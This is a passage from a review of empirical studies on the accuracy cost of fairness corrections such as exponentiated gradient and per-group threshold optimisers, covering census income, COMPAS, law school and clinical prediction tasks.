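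EG barely changed the error rate or the gap, but it made the model much worse at ranking people, as measured by AUC. Kenfack and colleagues attribute this to EG's random mixture, which loses calibrated scores in meeting the constraint. If the mixture has only one member, for example, its output is a yes-or-no label, and everyone with the same label ties. The AUC then equals the label's balanced accuracy, even if the classifier's original scores ranked people well.

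The lower AUC therefore comes mostly from EG's output format, and it matters only to users who need a ranking. A bank that approves or rejects each applicant independently would lose little, but a hospital choosing the 100 patients at highest risk would lose a great deal. A threshold optimiser avoids this problem because it leaves the original scores available.

EG's remaining gap is also weak evidence of how well the method can work. Kenfack and colleagues varied what they describe as its tolerance for unfairness from 0.01 to 0.90, but the FNR gap stayed between 7.0 and 8.0 points, with no steady trend. A tolerance of 0.90 should allow a gap of up to 90 points in selection rates, so EG should have left the ordinary model unchanged, but it reduced that gap from 10.0 to 6.6 points. Both results would make sense if the experiment varied Fairlearn's `eps`, which limits the Lagrange multipliers,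 and left the slack at its default of 0.01.

Overfitting probably contributed as well. Constraining selection rates gave smaller FNR gaps, between 5.4 and 6.8 points, than constraining FNRs. If XGBoost fitted the training data almost perfectly, the FNRs in training were already nearly equal and EG had little to correct. A perfect classifier selects each group at its base rate, so the selection rates would still have differed, and constraining them could change the model.

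In a separate test, Kenfack and colleagues predicted incomes in Alabama, using sex, race and age in turn as the sensitive attribute. They combined EG with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. For sex, FairTFM matched or improved on EG's combinations of accuracy and error-rate gaps. For race, every method had larger gaps, and FairTFM was most competitive where the gaps were smallest. For age, split at 25, EG did better on both FNR parity and equalized odds. The ranking of methods can therefore change with the sensitive attribute, but one task in one state can't show that EG is generally better for age.

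Kenfack and colleagues did not include a threshold optimiser. Cruz and Hardt's findings suggest an alternative to FairTFM: setting a separate cut-off for each group on TabICLv2's more accurate scores. This would require knowing each person's group when making the decision, whereas FairTFM needs group labels only for the example rows in its input.

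## How the cost varies with the dataset and the sensitive attribute

The same correction can reduce accuracy by almost nothing on one dataset and by several points on another. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) tested this by changing only the outcome, keeping the people and their features the same. The usual task in the Adult data is to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. That was the 76th percentile of American incomes, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Ding and colleagues traced the data to the original census survey, recovered people's exact incomes and varied the cutoff from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each cutoff they trained boosted trees and corrected them in three ways: with a threshold optimiser, with EG, and with LFR, a method that re-encodes the features to hide the sensitive attribute.

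Enforcing either FNR parity or demographic parity (equal selection rates) reduced accuracy significantly more when the income cutoff between the two classes was near $25,000, roughly the median income, than when it was near $50,000. More than 300 fairness papers had used Adult by 2021, and many published accuracy losses therefore depend on the cutoff the dataset's creators happened to choose.

On newer census data, separate cut-offs for demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than one point in some US states and by nearly five in others. A model corrected for one state could lose its parity in another. Models corrected on national data from 2014 kept their parity through 2018, although their accuracy fell slightly.

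The FNR gap between Black and White people was 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 data (about 50,000 people) and 14.8 points in the larger 2018 data (1.6 million people). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because about 37 per cent of the people in the 2018 data earned more than $50,000, compared with 24 per cent of Americans in 1994.

### One threshold optimiser on eight tasks

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, by the independent researcher Nithin Narla, covers a wider range of subjects. Narla applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to eight prediction tasks from seven data sources. The law school data appear twice, once with race among the model's inputs and once without. The models were logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees with default settings, though three of the tasks had no random forest. Narla corrected each model separately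 for demographic parity and for equalized odds, both times using the cut-offs that maximised balanced accuracy.

The table gives the equalized-odds gap, in percentage points, before and after the equalized-odds correction. This gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between the best-off and worst-off groups.

| Task | Attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
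| COMPAS (reoffending) | race | 70.1 → 65.4 | 68.6 → 73.1 | 100.0 → 65.9 |
| Census income | race | 72.8 → 31.4 | 73.2 → 83.6 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law School, race as input | race | 54.3 → 6.0 | not tested | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law School, race removed | race | 54.3 → 6.1 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Student results, maths | sex | 20.4 → 18.8 | 26.3 → 18.0 | 31.4 → 11.4 |
| MEPS (use of health care) | race | 3.4 → 3.0 | 5.3 → 7.1 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
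| Lending Club (loan default) | income band | 3.8 → 4.7 | not tested | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Agricultural loans (default) | business type | 0.5 → 4.7 | not tested | 7.3 → 17.7 |

The gap in error rates narrowed in 12 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 points, but in only 3 of the 7 where it began below 10. The demographic-parity correction showed a similar pattern, narrowing the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases that began above 20 points and widening it in 3 of the 4 that began below 5. Narla therefore recommends measuring the gap before deciding whether to correct it.

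That is sensible advice, but there is little evidence of harm. The three gaps that widened came from two datasets and grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. A gap measured as the highest rate minus the lowest cannot fall below zero, so one that starts near zero has little room to shrink.

Narla's accuracy figures are also for the demographic-parity correction, so they can't be matched with the gaps in the table. The correction lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points on COMPAS and the census data, and boosted trees on COMPAS became slightly more accurate. On MEPS, accuracy fell by between 7.1 and 13.3 points. On the law school data without race as an input, it fell by 15.9 points for boosted trees, 14.8 for logistic regression and 1.0 for the random forest, although the gap in selection rates shrank from about 33 points to about 1 in all three. Unless the random forest was far less accurate than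 the other two to begin with, demographic parity on these data does not require losing close to 15 points of accuracy.

### Gaps that a handful of people determine

The 100-point gap for boosted trees on COMPAS is largely due to very small groups in the test set. Of the 1,235 defendants, only seven were Asian and one was Native American. With one person in a group, an error rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, so a single prediction can decide the whole gap. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records reduced the gap to 29.6 points. The census test set also had very small groups, with five people in one Alaska Native category and 25 in another that combined American Indians and Alaska Natives.

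Leaving out these groups also reverses several results for demographic parity. The table shows the gap in selection rates, in percentage points, before and after that correction.

| Test data | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all groups | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
| COMPAS, groups of 30 or more | 38.5 → 18.7 | 20.2 → 16.3 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
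| Census, all groups | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Census, groups of 30 or more | 30.1 → 11.4 | 27.6 → 17.7 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

The corrected COMPAS gaps of 71.4 and 57.1 points equal five sevenths and four sevenths, as a comparison between seven people and one person would produce. The excluded groups contain 8 of the 1,235 COMPAS records and 30 of the 20,000 census records. Without them, the correction narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps instead of 9.

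The problem is wider than these two datasets. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of group differences, including the highest-minus-lowest gap that Fairlearn reports, are too large on average. Random error pushes some groups' observed rates up and others' down, which spreads the rates out even if the true rates are equal. For the variance across groups, the excess has a simple form:

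expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average sampling variance

The last term is large when groups are small. If six hypothetical groups each had a true TPR of 70 per cent and 30 positives in the test set, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 21 points between the highest and lowest observed TPRs. Narla's minimum of 30 records per group is low for a study of FNRs, because only some of those records are positives.

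Dropping small groups from an audit leaves out people who may already be badly served. Lum and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. They also subtract a second term because the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds sampling error of its own. On the Adult data, group differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after this correction.

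### Cut-offs fitted on memorised data

The one other large gap that widened was in a random forest that predicted students' maths results. After the demographic-parity correction, the difference in selection rates between the sexes rose from 23.5 to 36.3 percentage points. The optimiser had set its cut-offs on training records that the forest had classified perfectly, so the cut-offs worked poorly on new people.

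Narla repeated the correction with a quarter of the training data held back for choosing the cut-offs, and the gap fell to 0.7 points. This also helped the random forest on MEPS, which had fitted 99.6 per cent of its training records. The original correction had widened its gap from 8.9 to 25.3 points, but with cut-offs chosen on held-out data, the correction narrowed the gap from 8.6 to 3.7.

Logistic regression and boosted trees improved less with held-out cut-offs than without them on both datasets, perhaps because the models had fewer records to learn from and the optimiser had only a quarter of the training data. The student figures are very uncertain. If Narla set aside a fifth of the 395 students for testing, as with COMPAS and the census data, the test set had 79 students. The standard error of a difference in selection rates would then be about 11 points, and the 7.6-point drop in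 accuracy that Narla reports for this forest would amount to six more wrong predictions.

### When the goal changes along with the constraint

Narla acknowledges a further problem with the paper's accuracy costs. The uncorrected models used scikit-learn's default decision rule, equivalent for these models to a cut-off of 0.5. That cut-off gives the fewest errors when scores are true probabilities (*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, 2026). The corrected models used cut-offs that maximised balanced accuracy, which gives positives and negatives equal weight however rare either is. Part of the measured cost therefore comes from this difference in objective.

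For a calibrated score, the cut-off that maximises balanced accuracy equals the base rate, p. Labelling someone with score r positive raises the true-positive rate in proportion to r / p and lowers the true-negative rate in proportion to (1 − r) / (1 − p). The gain exceeds the loss when r is above p. If 18 per cent of people are positive, the cut-off falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 borrowers are identical in every respect, and the positive label is default. In each group, 100 people score 0.6, 300 score 0.3, and 600 score 0.05. The score is calibrated, so 60 + 90 + 30 = 180 people in each group default. The classifier treats the groups alike, so their error rates are already equal and no fairness correction is needed.

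| Goal | Cut-off | FNR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Overall error rate | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 66.7% | 4.9% | 64.2% | 16.0% | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.18 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 76.4% | 28.0% | 0 |

Anyone comparing the first row with the second would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 12 points, although parity causes none of that drop here. The right comparison is between two classifiers that both maximise balanced accuracy, one with the parity constraint and one without. Narla did not run the unconstrained one.

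Under demographic parity, the share of Lending Club borrowers whom boosted trees predicted would default rose from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in every income quartile, although only 20 per cent defaulted. Parity did not require this increase, because it requires only that the quartiles have similar rates.

The same shift probably explains some of the apparent harm on the agricultural loans. Predicted defaults rose from about 2 per cent to between 16 and 19 per cent for every type of business. The gap in selection rates grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points, yet the rate for partnerships moved from 0.65 to 1.04 times the rate for corporations. The initial gap was small in points, despite the large relative difference, because the classifier predicted so few defaults.

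In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, the same confound causes a large distortion. Under equalized odds, the threshold optimiser lowered accuracy in the worst-off subgroup by 13.3 points on average, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. The optimiser's objective also varies between studies. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), on treatment for opioid use disorder, describes its optimiser as minimising a classification error metric.

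The *Credit Loan Decisions* example in Fairlearn's documentation comes closer to a fair comparison. It uses records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with an artificial interest feature added to create a disparity between the sexes. The uncorrected model was trained on equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters, so its ordinary cut-off already gave the two classes equal weight. It had higher false negative and false positive rates for women. A threshold optimiser with an equalized-odds constraint reduced the gap between the sexes to 3.6 percentage points in false negative rate and 0.3 points in false positive rate.

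Balanced accuracy fell from 80.2 to 76.2 per cent. With a default rate of 22 per cent, the overall error rate implied by the published rates rose from 20.4 to 25.6 per cent. Equalized odds holds both groups to the lower ROC curve, and the artificial feature had made prediction worse for women, so the correction made it worse for men as well. A change of goal explains little of the loss.

The same example includes a classifier from EG's mixture that kept balanced accuracy near 80 per cent but left gaps of 8.7 points in FNR and 8.2 in FPR. This is another comparison at unequal slack, which Cruz and Hardt criticised. Fairlearn also picked the classifier by its results on the test data.

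Researchers can avoid the confound by fixing the cut-off or the goal in advance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses one cut-off, set before training, for every method it compares. It also retrains its own method, which penalises differences between intersecting groups, at nine cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9. Disparity never rose on Adult, fell on COMPAS from 0.2 upwards, and hardly changed on the German credit data, where there was little to reduce.

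### How often accuracy falls

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on eight combinations of dataset and attribute, using seven kinds of model and 50 random splits of the data. Accuracy fell significantly in 66 per cent of the applications, while the gap in false negative rates between groups narrowed significantly in only 52 per cent. Fairness and predictive performance, each averaged over several measures, both got worse in 25 per cent of cases.

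These percentages measure how often a change occurred, not how large it was. With 50 repetitions, a drop of a fraction of a point can be statistically significant. A later study, *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), applied 11 methods to five datasets and found that accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average, and by 1.3 points with equalized-odds post-processing. One method, designed for whichever fairness measure the user picks, lost 6.3 points, while three others lost 0.1 points or less.

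Both studies used AIF360's post-processor, which works on predicted labels, so their figures may overstate what a score-based threshold optimiser would lose. Neither study tested exponentiated-gradient reductions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with simply replacing some of the model's predictions, chosen at random, with the more common label. This narrows the gap by making the predictions less informative for everyone, so a useful method should lose less accuracy for the same reduction. By this standard, the methods did best on COMPAS, where the two outcomes are almost equally common, and worst on a bank marketing dataset, where 87 per cent of people have the same outcome. A correction that changes the balance between FNR and FPR reduces accuracy more when one outcome is much more common than the other, as the invented loan example illustrates.

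*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of data. They paired 44 datasets with the available sensitive attributes to make 136 scenarios. In each, they trained an ordinary logistic regression and applied seven fairness methods, including grid search and separate cut-offs for each group. With five random splits, this gave 5,440 models.

Many corrections changed fairness or performance by no more than 0.01, on scales from 0 to 1. Among the larger changes, better fairness often came with worse prediction. Grid search tended to rank well, but no method was consistently best, and rankings varied considerably between scenarios.

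Simson and colleagues then trained random forests to predict from a dataset's properties how well each method would work on it. For changes in the equalized-odds gap, how accurately the other features predict the sensitive attribute mattered for all the methods, while differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some and hardly at all for others. These results only loosely support Menon and Williamson's theory, in which parity reduces accuracy little if the features are poor predictors of which group a truly positive person belongs to, because an importance score does not show whether a property helps or hinders a method, and the analysis concerned the gap, not the loss of accuracy.

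### Sex, race and age

The result can change with the sensitive attribute even when the dataset and methods stay the same. In the Adult data, 15 per cent of the corrections for sex narrowed the gap but lost more performance than Chen, Zhang and colleagues' crude alternative, compared with 8 per cent of those for race. Equalized-odds post-processing gave the best trade-off in 13 per cent of the scenarios for sex and 4 per cent of those for race. It never gave the best trade-off for sex or race on COMPAS, or for sex or age on the German credit data.

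None of this makes error rates inherently more costly to equalise for one attribute than for another. In the Adult dataset, 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women have high incomes, but such differences vary from dataset to dataset. Age is especially hard to generalise about because researchers have to choose where to divide young from old.

Correcting for one attribute can also widen the gap for another. Chen, Sarro and colleagues found that it did so in 57.5 per cent of scenarios on average, and that the change was large and statistically significant in 29.1 per cent. Equalized-odds post-processing widened the other gap least often, in 22.5 per cent of scenarios. One of the worst methods widened it in 85 per cent. That method changes only uncertain predictions, giving good outcomes to the disadvantaged group and bad ones to the advantaged group. When it corrects for sex, it tends to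 help White women and harm men who are not White, which widens the gap by race.

| Dataset | Attributes | Correcting for the first widened the gap for the second | Correcting for the second widened the gap for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex, race | 44.7% | 56.8% |
| COMPAS | sex, race | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| Credit card default | sex, age | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| MEPS, 2015 file | sex, race | 74.2% | 64.4% |
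| MEPS, 2016 file | sex, race | 48.5% | 51.5% |

Chen, Sarro and colleagues suggest that the side effect is weaker when the same people tend to be advantaged on both attributes. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between this overlap and the frequency of harm was −0.64. That explanation is doubtful because the two MEPS files, which come from the same survey, have almost the same overlap but differ by up to 26 points in the frequency of harm. The overlap was also slight in every dataset, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10.

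Correcting for both attributes at once, rather than one, added little to the overall error. The average loss of accuracy rose from 1.8 to 2.0 points, though for equalized-odds post-processing it fell from 1.3 to 1.2. The drop in the F1 score, averaged over the two classes, grew from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. Reporting only accuracy can therefore miss some of the extra loss in performance, and averaging over everyone can hide losses in the smallest intersecting groups.

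### Changes in gap and error side by side

Each result below gives the change in the gap between groups' selection rates and the change in the overall error rate, both in percentage points, for the same model and constraint. All of the results concern demographic parity, so they do not estimate how FNR parity would affect the error rate. COMPAS and Narla's census results are absent because tiny groups distort their gaps. Narla's error figures include the effect of the change of goal, and the student figures come from a very small test set.

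In the census comparison by Ding and colleagues, correcting each state's model separately gave 80.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.2 per cent for a single national correction. The uncorrected state models were also more accurate than the uncorrected national model, so correction raised the error by nearly the same amount in both cases.

| Dataset | Attribute | Method and model | Constraint | Change in gap | Change in error | Source |
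|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | race | threshold optimiser, logistic regression | demographic parity | −31.9 | +14.8 | Narla |
| Law School | race | threshold optimiser, random forest | demographic parity | −32.4 | +1.0 | Narla |
| Law School | race | threshold optimiser, boosted trees | demographic parity | −32.8 | +15.9 | Narla |
| Student results, maths | sex | threshold optimiser, random forest | demographic parity | +12.8 | +7.6 | Narla |
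| Student results, maths | sex | threshold optimiser, boosted trees | demographic parity | −2.2 | +7.6 | Narla |
| Census income, national | race (Black, White) | threshold optimiser, boosted trees | demographic parity | −17.4 | +2.5 | Ding and colleagues |
| Census income, state by state | race (Black, White) | threshold optimiser, boosted trees | demographic parity | −16.3 | +2.6 | Ding and colleagues |
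| Census income, national | race (Black, White) | LFR, boosted trees | demographic parity | −1.1 | +3.0 | Ding and colleagues |
| Census income, state by state | race (Black, White) | LFR, boosted trees | demographic parity | −2.9 | +3.4 | Ding and colleagues |

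## Studies on patient records and medical images

Hospitals usually respond to a positive prediction of illness with a test, a treatment or a phone call. A false alarm causes the patient some worry and lost time, while a missed patient goes without help that might have worked. In kidney disease, for example, treatment can delay the need for dialysis or a transplant. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, therefore treat missed cases as the main fairness concern and measure fairness by false negative rate (FNR) parity.

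Researchers have mostly tested the corrections retrospectively, by training a model on old records and counting the past patients it would have labelled wrongly. These studies measure how a correction changes the error rates, but not whether it would have improved anyone's health, because no clinician acted on the labels. The records also contain only what someone wrote down, so a patient with undiagnosed dementia counts as not having it. Past care can also make a correct prediction look like an error, for example when a model flags a high-risk patient whom extra attention kept in treatment.

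### Predicting who leaves opioid treatment

In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues tested both methods on 366,825 American outpatient records from 2015 to 2019. Each record covers one episode of treatment with methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone, so one person can appear several times. About 84 per cent of the records are for White patients and 16 per cent for Black patients.

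The main task was to predict premature discontinuation, which happened in 53 per cent of episodes for White patients and 60 per cent for Black patients. The true negatives include people who completed treatment, but also those who were expelled by the clinic, went to jail or died. The models used 25 facts recorded at admission and predicted only moderately well, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69.

The uncorrected models flagged Black patients far more often. They missed 43 to 49 per cent of the White patients who left and 18 to 25 per cent of the Black patients who left. The ratio of the lower to the higher true positive rate was about 0.70. In the linear and tree models, exponentiated gradient raised this ratio to between 0.95 and 0.98, and separate cut-offs for each group raised it to between 0.98 and 1.00.

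| Model and correction | FNR, White | FNR, Black | FPR, White | FPR, Black | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 43% | 18% | 35% | 65% | 39.0% |
| with EG | 33% | 34% | 50% | 51% | 39.0% |
| with cut-offs | 25% | 25% | 57% | 57% | 39.7% |
| Random forest | 46% | 24% | 28% | 54% | 37.7% |
| with EG | 26% | 27% | 49% | 52% | 36.8% |
| with cut-offs | 38% | 39% | 37% | 40% | 37.6% |
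| Boosted trees | 44% | 21% | 30% | 57% | 37.4% |
| with EG | 25% | 24% | 50% | 54% | 36.6% |
| with cut-offs | 38% | 38% | 37% | 38% | 37.6% |

EG lowered the overall error of both tree models by almost a percentage point. A parity constraint cannot lower the minimum achievable error, so the uncorrected models cannot have been using their most accurate cut-offs. EG raised the share of patients flagged from just under half to about 63 per cent, and flagging more people improves accuracy when more than half of those added leave. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates, fell by about 0.6 points in both models.

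Logistic regression lost more, with its balanced accuracy falling from 61.0 per cent to 58.4 per cent under EG and to 58.9 per cent with separate cut-offs. The published accuracy for logistic regression with EG is doubtful, because it implies an error of 39.0 per cent, while the table's error rates for the two groups imply 40.9 per cent.

For ethnicity and age, the TPR ratios in these three models started between 0.75 and 0.81. Separate cut-offs raised them to at least 0.98, and EG raised them to between 0.87 and 0.99. The gaps between the sexes were below three points, and Wang and colleagues report no correction for sex.

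Parity sometimes meant finding fewer of the patients at risk of leaving, which would defeat the purpose for a clinic that wanted to reach more of them in time. When the optimiser set a separate cut-off for each age group in the logistic regression, the FNR rose in all three groups, from 38, 40 and 26 per cent to between 44 and 45 per cent. False alarms became rarer in every group, but the overall error still rose from 39.0 to 40.5 per cent.

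The second task was to predict who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, as 39 per cent did. Staying was the positive label, so a false positive was a patient wrongly predicted to stay. Setting a separate cut-off for each race raised the logistic regression's false positive rate from 11 to 39 per cent for White patients and from 25 to 39 per cent for Black patients. A clinic that used these predictions to decide whom to call would have missed more of the patients about to leave in both groups.

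The threshold optimiser raised overall error on this task from 35.7 to 39.1 per cent, but parity explains little of the increase, because exponentiated gradient came close to parity with an error of 35.8 per cent. The optimiser's cut-offs also lowered the false negative rates from 75 and 54 per cent to 39 per cent in both groups, and raised balanced accuracy from 57.7 to 60.8 per cent. The optimiser was therefore probably maximising balanced accuracy or something close to it, the same change of objective that inflated Narla's accuracy losses.

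With age as the sensitive attribute, the two methods moved the error rates of the same logistic regression in opposite directions. Exponentiated gradient left a false negative rate of about 80 per cent and a false positive rate between 11 and 13 per cent in every age group. Separate cut-offs for each age group produced a false negative rate of 32 per cent and a false positive rate of 50 per cent. Both results are close to equalized odds, but a clinic would treat very different numbers of people under each, so a parity constraint does not fully describe a clinical policy.

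### Why cut-offs failed on the neural network

Separate cut-offs worked much less well on the neural network. For premature discontinuation, the TPR ratio between racial groups rose only from 0.67 to 0.83, and the FPR rose for both groups, to about 47 per cent for White patients and 67 per cent for Black patients. For retention, the TPR ratio between age groups stayed near 0.3. Wang and colleagues did not try EG on the network because they considered weighted training unstable for neural networks.

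They suggest that the network's scores were polarised (close to 0 or 1), which left little room to move a cut-off. Polarisation alone should not matter, because pushing scores towards the extremes leaves the ROC curves unchanged, but it can be a problem if many patients have exactly the same score or the software searches a coarse grid of cut-offs. The network's AUC was 0.66, about the same as the logistic regression's, so its ranking was good enough for cut-offs to work. The failure more likely came from how the software read or applied the scores than from a limit of the method.

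Wang and colleagues also retrained the models without race as an input. In the logistic regression, this narrowed the racial gap in FPR from 30 to 17 points, while the AUC fell by only 0.001. In a rerun on records from 2020 to 2023, the uncorrected models' error rates for premature discontinuation differed less by race, by 14 to 18 points instead of 25 to 30.

### One cut-off for every chest radiograph

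The opioid models ranked Black and White patients about equally well, with AUCs that differed by less than three points, but their error rates differed by more than twenty percentage points. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether the same is true of chest radiographs. They used nine image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a logistic regression on each encoder's output for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Each of the 117 models had a single cut-off, chosen to detect 80 per cent of cases in the validation data.

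Two of the hospitals, both in the United States, had recorded patients' race. No model showed a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital, but the FPR differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 points respectively. Between the sexes, the AUC differed significantly in only one of five datasets, while the FPR differed significantly in four.

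Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, Hispanic patients had a lower median FPR than White patients (13 per cent against 28 per cent) but a higher median FNR (50 per cent against 30 per cent). The shared cut-off was effectively stricter for Hispanic patients, so their lower FPR did not mean that they got better care. If the two groups' ROC curves coincide, a lower cut-off for Hispanic patients could equalise both error rates.

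Retraining the encoders did not remove the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues trained another 22 encoders, some on equal numbers of images from each racial category. The median gap in FPR within hospitals was 9.6 points for the models trained on balanced data and 8.9 points for the others. An encoder with random weights had a gap of 9.3 points. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that hospitals could examine each group's cut-off before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing the cut-offs.

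The evidence is weaker for missed cases than for false alarms. No racial difference in FNR was significant within either hospital, probably because far fewer images show a finding than show none. The tests could also have failed to detect real differences in ranking, because at the first hospital an AUC gap typically had to exceed about eight points to be significant, and the median observed gap was six. For age, the AUC differed significantly in 64 of the 117 models, so in those models moving cut-offs could not fully align both error rates between age groups without making predictions worse for some groups.

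The study also casts doubt on simpler audits. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the hospitals, the racial difference in AUC became significant in 40 models because the hospitals had different mixes of patients. They also shuffled race at random among the patients and tested for gaps. Tests that treated several images of one patient as independent found a significant FPR gap about half the time. Resampling whole patients instead reduced this to the expected 5 per cent.

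### Kidney failure, a rare outcome

Nakamoto and colleagues used primary care records of 67,901 high-risk patients with chronic kidney disease, of whom 4 per cent developed kidney failure in 2019. They compared an ordinary logistic regression with a version that is penalised when the average predicted risk of true positives is lower in a minority group than among White patients. None of the models used race or ethnicity as an input. The penalised version uses Agarwal and colleagues' technique of enforcing fairness by weighting training examples, but with a separate penalty for each group, chosen by random search.

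| Method | Accuracy | FNR | FNR gap, Black | FNR gap, Hispanic non-white | FNR gap, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95% | 62% | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Penalised, highest TPR | 95% | 61% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalised, smallest Asian gap | 90% | 69% | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| EG, setting 0.1 | 96% | 86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EG, setting 0.01 | 95% | 96% | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Grid search | 40% | 17% | 0 | 0 | 17 |

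The gaps are in percentage points relative to White patients, and zero means that the group's false negative rate was no higher than theirs. One version of the penalised regression removed two of the three gaps with no visible loss of accuracy. The exponentiated-gradient method missed at least 86 per cent of cases, and Nakamoto and colleagues reasonably call such results inappropriate for this use.

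However, the comparison is unfair to EG. The penalised regression labelled anyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent as positive, which amounts to treating a missed case as 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. EG ran with its package's default settings, which minimise the unweighted error rate. When only 4 per cent of patients have the outcome, a classifier that labels everyone negative is 96 per cent accurate, so minimising that error rate tends to produce a classifier that misses most cases. A fair test would give both methods the same weights for the two kinds of error.

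Even the penalised regression's results should be treated with caution. The paper's separate breakdown of the uncorrected model shows the same false negative rate for Black and White patients, 62 per cent, but its comparison of methods starts from a six-point gap. The Asian group had only about 100 cases. In simulations with moderately sized groups, the penalty narrowed the average gap by eight points and lowered accuracy by three. With three small groups, it narrowed the gap by seven points and lowered accuracy by the same amount.

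### Penalties and post-processing in other clinical work

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) got more discouraging results in an earlier study of fairness penalties, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained models on 25 combinations of health database, outcome and sensitive attribute, penalising differences between groups in the distribution of predicted risks, either among all patients or among patients with the same true outcome. Performance within groups got worse almost everywhere, by several measures.

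That result comes from a much stricter requirement than FNR parity at a single cut-off, so it does not estimate the loss from parity at one cut-off. It requires the predicted risks of patients who had the outcome to have the same distribution in every group, which makes the FNRs equal at every possible cut-off. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah also doubted that any such criterion was enough, because it ignores why a health disparity exists and what an intervention would do about it. They urged researchers to "step outside the algorithmic fairness frame" and study how hospitals actually use the predictions.

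Clinical researchers have continued to favour methods that change how a model is trained. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) includes 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, of which 176 intervened during training and 31 adjusted the output of a finished model. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026) adds a category for changes to an algorithm's design, including predicting a different outcome. Such a change can help when the recorded outcome is a poor measure of need, a problem that adjusting the cut-off cannot fix.

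Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, compared seven ways of adjusting a trained model on four medical datasets and four others. Equalized-odds post-processing considerably narrowed the gaps between groups but lost more performance than the two best alternatives. One sets a cut-off for each group so that the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate matches the population's, and the other changes only the predictions close to the cut-off.

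The methods generally lost more performance on the medical data, where one outcome was often much rarer than the other. For equalized odds, Dang and colleagues used AIF360's label-based method, and its reliance on labels explains part of its loss. It was still among the most reliable methods on medical data with a rare outcome and a small disadvantaged group. Methods that estimate a distribution of scores for each group do poorly on such data because there are so few people to estimate it from.

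Cut-offs chosen for another purpose can also narrow an FNR gap. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (2025), the researchers used validation data to choose a cut-off for each racial and ethnic group so that the number of predicted cases matched the number of actual ones. One of the ordinary supervised models had predicted 29 to 53 per cent too many cases, depending on the group. The new cut-offs corrected this and reduced the differences in TPR.

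### Equal risks and different cut-offs

Many clinicians would object to separate cut-offs even if they did not reduce accuracy, because two patients with the same risk can then get different treatment. The objection has a formal basis when a score is calibrated in every group and treatment has the same benefits and harms for everyone. The best cut-off then depends only on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and Cruz and Hardt prove that this single cut-off minimises the loss in each group. FNR parity usually requires a different cut-off in at least one group. In the invented example that introduced the threshold optimiser, the cut-offs moved to 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B, so a patient with a 50 per cent risk would be eligible for treatment only in group B.

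One reply is that treatment may not do the same good to everyone. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) builds on a standard measure of clinical value:

net benefit = true positives / N − t / (1 − t) × false positives / N

where N is the number of patients and t is the cut-off at which treatment is just worthwhile. At the kidney study's 15 per cent, each false positive cancels about 0.18 of a true positive. The subgroup version also counts the people who would have stayed well anyway and allows for how effective the treatment is. If a drug works better or has milder side effects in one group, that group's best cut-off is lower, and the benefit to the whole population is the weighted average of the benefits to the groups.

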